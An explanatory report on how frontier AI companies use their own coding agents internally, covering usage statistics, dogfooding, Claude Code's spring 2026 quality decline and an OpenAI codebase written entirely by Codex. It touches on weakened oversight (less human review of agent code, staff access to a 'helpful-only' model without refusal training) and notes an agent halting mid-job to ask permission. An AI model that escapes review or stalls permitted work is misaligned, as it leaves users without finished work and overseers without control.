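# How AI companies use their own models at work, and what it does to oversight and culture

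## What internal use of AI means at a company that makes it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write prose and write software. People in the field call these companies frontier developers. They sell access to their models (Anthropic's are called Claude, and OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT), and their own employees also use the models every day. Engineers give them programming tasks, lawyers and recruiters use them for office work, and researchers use them to run experiments that feed into the next model. Internal use is the use of a model by the staff and systems of the company that made it, often before the public can get it. Part of this is what software companies call dogfooding, which means using one's own product for real work to find its faults.

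Writers on regulation tend to speak of "internal deployment", which has a narrower meaning than internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization", almost the same wording as in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research. Read strictly, this definition covers an unreleased model that only staff can use, but not an OpenAI recruiter's use of the same product that customers buy. Most of the companies' usage figures count activity in a product, whichever model it runs on, so the wider meaning fits the evidence better. Two 2025 state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover internal use, although Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines "extensively", a word that helps to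 decide when the duties begin.

### The path of a code change

The companies rely on their models most heavily for software, which engineers change by a routine that non-programmers can understand. Suppose customers report that the export button on a web page does nothing. The program behind the page is a large collection of text files, and the whole team works from one shared copy, the codebase. An engineer first makes a branch, a separate copy where unfinished work can't affect colleagues. There she finds the lines that control the button, edits them, and saves the edit as a commit, with a short note. Then she runs the tests, which are small programs that each run some part of the software and compare the result with the correct one. One test might simulate a click on the button and fail if the click produces no file.

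Once the tests pass, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring her changes into the shared codebase. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, lists what a pull request brings together: the discussion, the history of edits, the results of automated checks, and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what changed. A colleague reads the diff, asks about particular lines, and may want a different solution. When the required reviews and checks are complete, somebody merges the request, and everyone else then builds on the changed version. Customers see the repaired button only after the company releases it.

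A person used to do the thinking at every step of a code change, from picking the task to approving the merge. A model can now take over any of these steps, but a published figure usually describes only one. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. This figure covers the editing step and doesn't show who chose the tasks or how closely anyone read the diffs.

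### From pasted snippets to agents

In the same essay, Anthropic divides its own history into stages. From 2021 to 2023, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025, they asked early chatbots for short pieces of code. The chatbots made no changes themselves, so engineers copied each piece into their text editors, ran the tests, and gave the chatbot the error message if a test failed.

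Coding agents came next. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, using the result of each step in the next. Anthropic's is Claude Code, first offered as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI's is Codex, which followed that April. An engineer could now describe the broken button in a sentence and leave the agent to find the lines and rewrite them. In what Anthropic describes as the present stage, agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents build and train models on their own. The boundaries between stages are loose, and elsewhere in the essay Anthropic says Claude began to run code in 2025.

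Pasting code was slow, but it meant that a person had handled every piece before it entered a file. An engineer who delegates to an agent may not see any code until the pull request, when the whole change is finished. If several agents have split the job, there may be a lot of code by then.

### OpenAI's switch to Codex

OpenAI has measured how far its staff have moved from chatbots to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's workers with business customers and individual users. OpenAI staff and academics wrote the paper, and OpenAI paid two of the academics as contractors for the work. The main measure is the share of output tokens from ChatGPT and Codex combined that came from Codex. Output tokens are the units of text a model writes, each roughly a word or part of one.

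According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), that fraction was under 10% for the average employee through August 2025. Engineers switched first, and Codex accounted for most of the average engineer's use by December 2025 and 99% by June 2026. Legal, finance and recruiting passed the halfway mark only around April 2026, but they switched much faster. Johnston and colleagues found that in functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex rose from close to zero in January to about 20% of output tokens in early April, and to about 75% within another month. The jump coincided with a company campaign of training sessions and regular feedback, so it reflects management effort as well as what the software had become able to do.

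By June 11, 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across the two products. Its share was 63.3% among business customers and 16.5% among individual users.

For the average OpenAI employee, though, the company gives a lower figure, "more than 85%", and heavy users account for the gap. In an office of two people, one might run agents all day and generate a million output tokens, all in Codex, while the other asks ChatGPT a few questions and generates a thousand, none in Codex. The average of their personal shares is 50%, yet Codex made 99.9% of the office's tokens. Johnston and colleagues report the same pattern among engineers at customer firms, with an average personal share of 26.8% and a total share of 88.3%. So the lower OpenAI figure is the better guide to how an ordinary employee there works.

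Neither figure measures how much of OpenAI's work Codex does. The denominator includes only text from OpenAI's two products, so it leaves out a contract that a lawyer drafted by hand. An agent that spends an hour reading, editing and retesting a file also writes far more than a chatbot answering a question, which raises Codex's share even where people get the same thing done. The trade publication Virtualization Review (2026) noted that output tokens are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value. Some use of Codex is also presumably plain conversation rather than delegation, since about 40% of exchanges in the week before June 11 called on no outside tool. The token share does show which product employees turn to, and that people in every department changed their habits in less than a year.

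On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the recent daily figure was about 71 hours, which is possible because one person can run many agents at once. In the preceding week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of business users never ran two at once. Usage grew in every department. OpenAI reports that between November 2025 and June 2026 the median person's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. People also did work outside their job descriptions, and more than a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding.

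Agent use at OpenAI has continued to grow. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), a news account of a report OpenAI published in November, puts each researcher's use in October at the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic studied how much of its staff's work involved AI, and it published the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length, and used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

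These numbers are uncertain, partly because the respondents were volunteers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to estimate from memory what percentage of their work had "involved Claude/other AI tools" twelve months before. They chose from five bands, each 20 points wide, so the earlier figure, 28%, is an average over broad ranges. A task also counts as having "involved" Claude if the engineer asked it a single question. When Anthropic asked how much work people could "fully delegate", more than half chose the lowest band, 0–20%. Some took the phrase to mean no checking and others a light check, but on either reading most respondents were working alongside the model and reviewing its output.

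Debugging was the most common use. Every day, 55% of respondents used Claude to debug, 42% to explain existing code, and 37% to build new features. The transcripts show a shift towards larger jobs. Between February and August, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Over the same period, the average longest run of consecutive actions by Claude Code in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Because of the team's sampling method, the task shares describe the mix of work, not its volume.

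Departments used Claude Code quite differently. The security team spent 48.9% of its use on understanding code, much of it written by others, while non-technical employees spent 51.5% of theirs on debugging, such as fixing network problems. These findings all predate the models of 2026. The best models Anthropic's staff had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the answers about delegation in particular may be out of date.

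### How the makers differ from other heavy users

Many other companies now use agents heavily, but plugin use is far more common at OpenAI than at even its heaviest business customers. Plugins are add-ons that connect Codex to other software or package a routine for reuse. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 21% of active users at "frontier firms", the top 10% of its business customers by usage, use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. At OpenAI itself, 95% of employees do. The gap between OpenAI and frontier firms is therefore much larger than the gap between frontier and typical firms.

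Johnston and colleagues accept that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, and list some reasons: staff know the models well, face no usage limits, and have managers who want them to use the tools. They still present the company as a view of what work may look like elsewhere once other workers have the same advantages. That is fair for some of the differences, since any firm can run training sessions and prices may drop. But other differences come from being the maker, and a customer does not acquire those by adopting the tool more thoroughly.

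AI companies sell the models they use at work, which changes what that use costs them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher's use in October 2026 came to $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. Few customers would let an employee spend that much. Selling the models also affects the evidence about their use. The Next Web observed that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from a company with a direct financial incentive to promote the product it is measuring. The numbers may still be accurate, but no outsider can check them.

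The makers can also change the tool. A customer who dislikes how an agent behaves can complain or adjust the available settings. Inside a developer, according to Kwon and Casper, some staff can rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model, connect it to internal systems, let it launch training runs, or use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model used inside the company may therefore behave differently from the one outsiders have tested.

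Employees also get new models early. The charts in Anthropic's June 2026 essay mark both the date when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and the date of its release. Between those dates, the company's own staff are the ones who find out how the model behaves in daily work.

Finally, the makers use the tool to build its successor. Anthropic's pre-training team, which handles the first and largest phase of training a model, devoted 54.6% of its Claude Code use in August 2025 to building new features, and much of that meant running extra experiments. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use therefore affects everything the public later receives. The best recent testimony is mixed on how much the tool contributes beyond labour. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and credited the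 models with helping to carry those ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his own main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Colleagues who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

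## Why developers use their own models first

Software companies were using their own unfinished products at work long before they had language models. The word "dogfooding" may come from 1970s television advertisements for Alpo dog food. Warren Harrison, then editor-in-chief of the magazine *IEEE Software*, recalled in 2006 that the actor Lorne Greene used to mention in them that he fed Alpo to his own dogs. Harrison also gave another possible origin, a story that the president of the pet food maker Kal Kan ate a can of its product at shareholders' meetings. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, sent a colleague an email headed "Eating our own Dogfood", challenging him to get more people inside the company to use its product, and the term spread from there. A few years later, the programmers building Microsoft's Windows NT operating system worked on computers that ran each day's new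 version of it. Early versions crashed often, and the programmers knew that any fault they introduced would hold up their colleagues.

### From prototype to release

Claude Code began as an internal tool of this kind. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, its creator, Boris Cherny, recalls that a colleague rejected his first pull request at Anthropic because he had written it by hand. Cherny then tried Clide, the company's experimental coding agent. It took about a minute to start and five more to do a basic task, and he still had to correct the result, but it worked. Later he built a small chat program in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, to avoid designing an interface. Once he let the model run commands, the program became far more useful than he had expected. Engineers across the company kept adopting it for months. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise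 Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use it.

New features also often start with something that annoys a member of the team. Cherny was tired of switching between two terminals, so he asked Claude for ideas and added a shortcut for typing commands directly into Claude Code. The team gives each new feature to Anthropic's staff first. At the time of the interview, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's strongest model, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team estimated that 70 or 80% of technical employees used the product every day. She thought the internal feedback channel got a new post about every five minutes. The team therefore learns quickly whether a feature is broken or unwanted, and fixes or drops it.

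The next stage adds some early customers, whom Wu encourages to give brutal feedback. Wu told the programmer Simon Willison that the final requirement before general release is a set number of active users and a set level of retention, meaning that people who try the feature keep using it (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

Models go through the loop too, but a fault in a model can be harder to repair than a fault in a menu. The team can sometimes fix it by rewriting the model's instructions, but otherwise the company has to change the model's training. Cherny said that Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code themselves and improve what they see going wrong. He added that all models look about equal until the task is hard enough, which is one reason to try them on real work. In *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview by the investment firm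 Sequoia Capital, the OpenAI researcher Hanson Wang described a fault that required training. OpenAI's models had become better than nearly all its staff at programming contests, yet they often wrote code that a professional wouldn't merge. The company therefore trained the model behind Codex to follow the habits of working engineers, such as matching the style of an existing codebase.

Wu's team also turns complaints into tests. Users dislike it, for example, when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and stops to ask whether it should continue. The team ranks complaints like this and writes tests for each in order, so that it can check later versions for the same problem. After release, complaints from outside users go through the same process.

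### What the companies say they gain

Anthropic's main argument for internal use is that it improves product quality. Wu told Willison that when staff can't do something with one of the company's products, they fix the product instead of finding another solution. Ordinary work turns up faults that tests miss because nobody predicted them.

Google has put more emphasis on speed. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic’s Claude Code amid internal challenges*, relaying Bloomberg, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that internal coding tools had been "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". In a leaked memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff to "turn our models into primary developers", according to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which summarised reporting by The Information. The same article describes plans for coding models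 that Google would train on its private codebase and reportedly could not release. Such models might speed up Google's research, but using them wouldn't really be dogfooding, because staff would gain no experience of the product that customers use.

Internal use also helps to sell the product. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* describes the habits of ten Anthropic teams and offers tips to "other organizations considering adoption". OpenAI's similar guide, *How OpenAI uses Codex*, puts staff testimonials next to sample prompts for readers to try. Anthropic gathered its examples by interviewing "power users", so employees who had given up on Claude Code were unlikely to appear. Its guide shows what enthusiasts can do with the tool, but not how often it disappoints users.

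The remaining reason is safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. It argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so a company should watch a small group of users before giving more people access.

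### Why staff are a poor sample

All of this depends on how well employees represent customers. Cherny thinks people who have solved a problem for themselves are more likely to have solved it for others. That is reasonable for a tool that engineers make for engineers, but engineers at an AI company are unusual.

Alexander Embiricos, who led OpenAI's Codex, told Sequoia Capital that before the product launched in 2025, many of the people trying an early version didn't find it very useful, while OpenAI's own staff did well with similar internal tools. The staff gave the agent many tasks at once, sometimes the same task several times, and kept whatever worked. On the night before the launch, an engineer described a stubborn animation bug to Codex and ran the request four times. Only the fourth attempt fixed it. A customer who tried once would quite likely have decided that the tool couldn't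 do the job. OpenAI discovered the problem only because it could compare outsiders with staff, and it changed its introduction for new users to encourage them to run many tasks in parallel.

OpenAI's employees can make four attempts because they have no usage limits. They also have more practice. OpenAI's engineers had largely switched to Codex by the start of 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of that year, so over four-fifths of the users at the end of June were not active at the start of the year.

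Staff also want the product to succeed, which affects how much Anthropic can learn from its retention rule. Willison thought the rule made a lot of sense, and it probably weeds out features that even friendly users abandon. But passing the rule is weaker evidence that a feature is good. An employee pays nothing for a mediocre feature and may keep using it because a colleague built it or because managers expect staff to use the company's tools, while a customer with the same opinion can leave.

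### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. At first it struggled to distinguish them from ordinary user feedback, and neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traced the decline to three product changes. These affected different groups of customers at different times, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

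On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons, and on high it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On most tasks in internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Customers soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. Its tests had detected the loss of quality in this case, but the company had underestimated how much customers would mind.

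Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can later refer back to why it made an edit. On March 26, Anthropic made a change meant to clear older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would be cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

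The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding, partly because it appeared only in sessions that users had left idle. Anthropic was also running an internal experiment with message queuing, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the related codebases, and the older Opus 4.6 didn't, though this test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about.

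The last change, on April 16, was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's requests, telling Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and, in most cases, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation it ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it removed the line on April 20. Few people would notice a 3% drop in a day's work, which may be why staff using the model didn't catch the problem.

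Customers noticed that something was wrong, and some investigated it in detail. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching the problem, and that it reasoned less deeply. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

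The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, since many had been using a version for testing new features. It also promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, and trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. InfoQ gives the different versions as one reason staff missed the faults, but this can only be part of the explanation. The display change hid the March 26 bug in the public version too, and staff could not have learned from using any version how customers would feel about the effort setting. Gradual releases may help more, because a problem then reaches fewer customers before somebody reports it.

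Microsoft had the same gap between staff and public versions in 2008, when its chief information officer admitted that employees were "always upgrading from a beta" and so tended to miss what customers went through. OpenAI tried to close the gap after similar complaints about Codex. It says in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it moved all internal use to its customers' setup while it investigated. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, writes that OpenAI published its findings on October 31, 2025, and had found no single large cause. By his account, a fault that affected Codex when it ran other programs had been in the public version since October 1. He reported it the following January, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. If his dates are right, putting every employee on the customers' setup was not enough to catch the fault.

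### When staff prefer a rival's tool

Loyalty may partly explain why employees praise their own company's products, but not why they would prefer a competitor's. In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on access to its Gemini models, wrote that Claude Code had matched a year of her team's work in an hour. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) reports that she soon clarified that it had built a "toy version", helped by the best ideas from that year. She also said Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects.

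By April the preference looked more general. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* quotes Bloomberg's report that some Google engineers preferred Claude Code. Google barred most staff from using rival tools on security grounds, but some teams at Google DeepMind, its AI research division, had access. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), a newsletter item, says that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave when somebody proposed removing Claude from everyone.

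Most of this is anonymous and second-hand, and none of it is a measured comparison, but Google's actions are consistent with it. Android Authority reports that the company formed a "strike team" to build better coding models because DeepMind engineers thought highly of Claude. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google gave more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5 in September, within quotas. A spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use selected outside models for specialised work.

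When an engineer prefers Claude, Google learns that it is behind, but not which part of its product is the problem. The people who spoke to Bloomberg complained that Google had scattered Gemini's abilities across half a dozen coding products, while Dogan said that both the models and the software around them needed work. If Google lets engineers choose and they take their hardest problems to Claude, it also gets fewer reports of how Gemini fails on such problems, which are the reports it most needs.

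A company that bans rival tools still gets those reports, but it can't learn whether its staff would choose its own tool over a rival's. Tom Yager made a similar point in the magazine *InfoWorld* in 2003. He thought Microsoft's use of Windows counted as some evidence because its managers were free to choose other software, whereas a Coca-Cola office that allows no Pepsi proves nothing. Microsoft's staff still seem to have some choice. Fortune (2026) reported that its major engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code, even though Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's usage figures leave out rival tools, so they can't show whether its engineers would choose Codex over Claude Code.

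## How a model writes the company's code

Suppose the engineer with the broken export button gives the job to a coding agent. She says what should happen when a customer clicks the button and might add a constraint, such as leaving the file format alone, but she doesn't have to suggest a fix. In June 2026 Anthropic said that people in its engineering work supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

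### From request to pull request

The agent first reads the standing instructions the team keeps in the codebase. Then it searches for the code behind the button, reads the files that look relevant, and runs commands to see how the program behaves. Each of these actions is a tool call. If a test fails, the agent can change its approach without anyone stepping in.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI codebase in which Codex can take a task from a single prompt to a merge. Codex first checks the state of the codebase, reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure. It then edits the code, runs the application to test the repair and records a second video of the result. It opens a pull request, responds to comments from people and other agents, and fixes any errors that stop the program from building. If a step needs human judgement, Codex consults a person; otherwise,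 it merges the change.

The videos save the engineer from repeating the test by hand, but they show only the situation the agent tested. If the export button fails only for customers with very large files, a video of a small file exporting correctly won't reveal the failure.

Most sessions still involve a person at some point. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an article about an October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce, reports that agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That presumably includes time when finished work is waiting for someone to look at it, so it doesn't show how often agents get stuck. The study itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), concludes that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Staff have responded with "meta-work", the study's term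 for setting up and supervising agents. According to Business Today, it grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

Agents also do more between human messages. In the transcripts from Anthropic's 2025 study, the longest run of tool calls roughly doubled in six months, while people sent fewer messages. The average difficulty of a session, which Anthropic rated from 1 to 5, also rose from 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task at 3.2 was finding out why a program couldn't load one of its components, while a typical task at 3.8 was building a cache, which stores recent results so the program doesn't have to recompute them.

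A February 2026 study found that the trend continued. From August to December 2025, human interventions per internal session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also found that success on the hardest tasks doubled over those months. The two studies can't form a single series, because the earlier one counted only 4.1 human messages per session in August, but both show people stepping in less often. The model may have needed less correction, or people may have been checking less. The counts alone can't show which, though the higher success rate supports the first explanation.

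### What engineers hand over and what they keep

When Anthropic interviewed its engineers and researchers in 2025, many said they delegated work they could check easily. One praised Claude for anything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". A chart, for example, may take an hour to program and a few seconds to check. People also delegated self-contained parts of a project, code they planned to throw away after an experiment, and work that bored them. On average, respondents to the accompanying survey said 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

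Some tasks were too small to delegate. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem" in which Claude began without his knowledge of how his team's code worked, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job himself. Engineers also kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Many expected to delegate more as models improved, and the growth of design and planning in the transcripts suggests that they were already doing so.

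Some engineers willingly used Claude in areas they didn't know well if the task looked simple. One relied on it for Git, the program that keeps the history of a codebase, because he didn't know Git well. Others used Claude only where they fully understood what it was doing. The second group has the better argument where mistakes could do serious harm, because a person who doesn't know an area is badly placed to judge whether a task in it is simple. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

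Engineers can also come to trust a model through the work they are least able to check. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he had first used only for routes he didn't know and later for his daily commute. He had at first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language he didn't know, but not in Python, which he knew. Good results in SQL would have encouraged him to delegate more, but he would have had trouble judging whether the SQL was good.

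Google's engineers described a similar range of uses in the same year. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research programme, DORA, analyses 1,110 written survey answers from the company's engineers. Most comments were about writing code, looking up information, reviewing code and testing it.

### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

The OpenAI codebase that Lopopolo describes began empty in late August 2025, when a small team set out to build a software product for internal use as an experiment. The team's rule was that no person would write any of the product's code, tests, documentation, internal tools or release settings. Codex, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, produced even the initial structure, guided by a few existing templates, and wrote the first version of its own standing instructions. The team chose this constraint so that it would have to build whatever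 agents needed to work quickly.

Five months later the codebase held about a million lines. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or one for about every 670 lines in the codebase. Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and says the rate rose as the team grew. The million lines include documentation and tools, so they overstate the size of the product. Hundreds of OpenAI staff had tried the product, some used it every day, and people outside the company were testing an early version.

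Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to a working environment that lacked the tools and structure Codex needed to pursue a large goal. When a task failed, the engineers usually worked out which tool, document or check was missing and had Codex build it, rather than just telling it to try harder. For example, testing by hand became a bottleneck as the code grew, so the team set up the application so that Codex could start a separate copy for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance data. An engineer could then ask for the program to start in under 800 milliseconds, because Codex could measure the time itself. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

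#### Where the team stored its instructions

The team keeps its instructions for Codex in a file called AGENTS.md, which the model receives with each task. At first the team tried to put all its guidance there. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the long file took up space that Codex needed for the task and the code. With so many rules marked as important, Codex tended to copy whatever pattern was nearby. People also stopped updating the file, and automated checks couldn't easily detect which parts were out of date.

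The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents. It points to a folder of documents that cover design decisions, product requirements, plans and known defects. One document records a quality grade for each part of the product. Automated checks test whether the documents are current and correctly linked. An agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

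Codex can't see a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in somebody's memory, so the team addressed the cold start problem by writing such decisions down where the agent could find them. This takes effort, and Anthropic's engineer may have been right to skip it for a single task, but the effort is easier to justify when agents will use the same document for hundreds of tasks.

The team also turned some of its design preferences into rules that software could enforce. Each area of the product has a fixed set of layers, from basic data definitions to the screens users see, and code in one layer may depend on other layers in only one direction. Codex wrote linters, programs that check code without running it, to reject any change that breaks this rule. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the fault. Other rules limit file size and standardise names.

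Within these rules, Codex can solve problems in its own way. Lopopolo accepts that the code won't always match human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". This standard doesn't require the code to be easy for people to read. That makes sense if agents will do all the later work, but a person may need to read the code when an agent fails.

#### How the team cleaned up decaying code

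Codex copies patterns in the codebase, including bad ones, so one clumsy solution can spread. For a time the team spent every Friday removing what it called "AI slop", but it couldn't keep up with the new code.

It then wrote a set of "golden principles" into the codebase. One requires Codex to use shared helper code instead of writing its own version. Another forbids it from guessing the format of incoming data. Codex tasks now run regularly in the background, look for code that breaks the principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with fixes. Lopopolo compares bad code to a high-interest loan, which is cheaper to pay off in small instalments than to leave growing. The comparison is reasonable, but the tasks can find only the kinds of problems that somebody has already described in a principle.

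#### What the experiment leaves open

Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. He doesn't explain how the team reached this figure, and there was no hand-written version for comparison. The conditions were also favourable, because the team had no old code to work around and its engineers worked for the company that makes the agent. Lopopolo warns that Codex's ability to complete whole features depends heavily on how this codebase is built, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment.

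He also says what the team doesn't know, most importantly whether the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. Companies often maintain software for decades, so five months of good results aren't enough to tell. The team is also still learning where human judgement adds the most and how to write it down for agents, and it can't predict how the arrangement will change as models improve.

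### How much of the code models write

OpenAI's team reached 100% model-written code by requiring it. The company-wide figures from Anthropic and Google are also high, but they measure different things.

Anthropic says it can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026 into its production code, which runs its live products and systems. Its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says in a footnote that the lower figure may be an underestimate, because its attribution system has gaps and because ordinary software, not people, generated some of the lines that it doesn't attribute to Claude.

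Anthropic gave a newer figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing, putting Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Claude's share may have risen since May, or Anthropic may have counted differently. The prospectus also warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics.

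Google's figures appear to show steady growth in the share of its new code that AI generates. Fortune (2024) reported from an October earnings call that the share was more than a quarter. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai put it at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Pichai (2026) adds in *Cloud Next '26* that engineers approved this code, but he doesn't define "new" or "AI-generated".

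The definition can make a large difference to the figure. In June 2024, four months before Google announced its "quarter", *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a share of 50%. That figure covered code completion, in which a model suggests how to continue the code an engineer is typing. It is the number of characters engineers accepted from the model divided by the total they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. If an engineer types 100 characters, accepts 100 from the model and pastes 200 from another file, the model's share is 50% by this method but only 25% of everything she added. A change of measure is a far more likely explanation for the gap between Google's two figures than a sharp fall in AI use over one summer, though the treatment of pasted text may not be the change responsible.

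The work behind the figures has also changed. An engineer using code completion looks at each suggestion before she accepts it. By April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who send off groups of agents to work on their own. Code produced either way counts as AI-generated, but the engineer may have looked at the agents' code much less closely.

Comparisons with other companies are harder still. Jacobs says in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Microsoft's figure of 20% to 30%, from April 2025, applied only to some projects. For late 2025, Meta wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted", which could include changes where the agent wrote very little. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. If every engineer on a team committed the same amount of code, the team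 could meet that target with AI writing anything from about 49% of its code to all of it.

Even with a shared definition, the percentage would be a poor guide to how much work people have handed over to AI. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 400 that she would never have written, AI's share rises from zero to 80%, although she writes as much as before. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai no longer considers the number meaningful, because AI now influences nearly every line that Google ships.

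### Work that would otherwise have waited

Agents do a good deal of work that nobody would have done by hand. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that this made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. It included nice-to-have dashboards, tedious documentation and tests, and experiments that weren't worth an engineer's time. Staff also fixed more "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code. Such fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in the usage data. The 27% figure is less certain, because people had to guess what they would have done without the tool.

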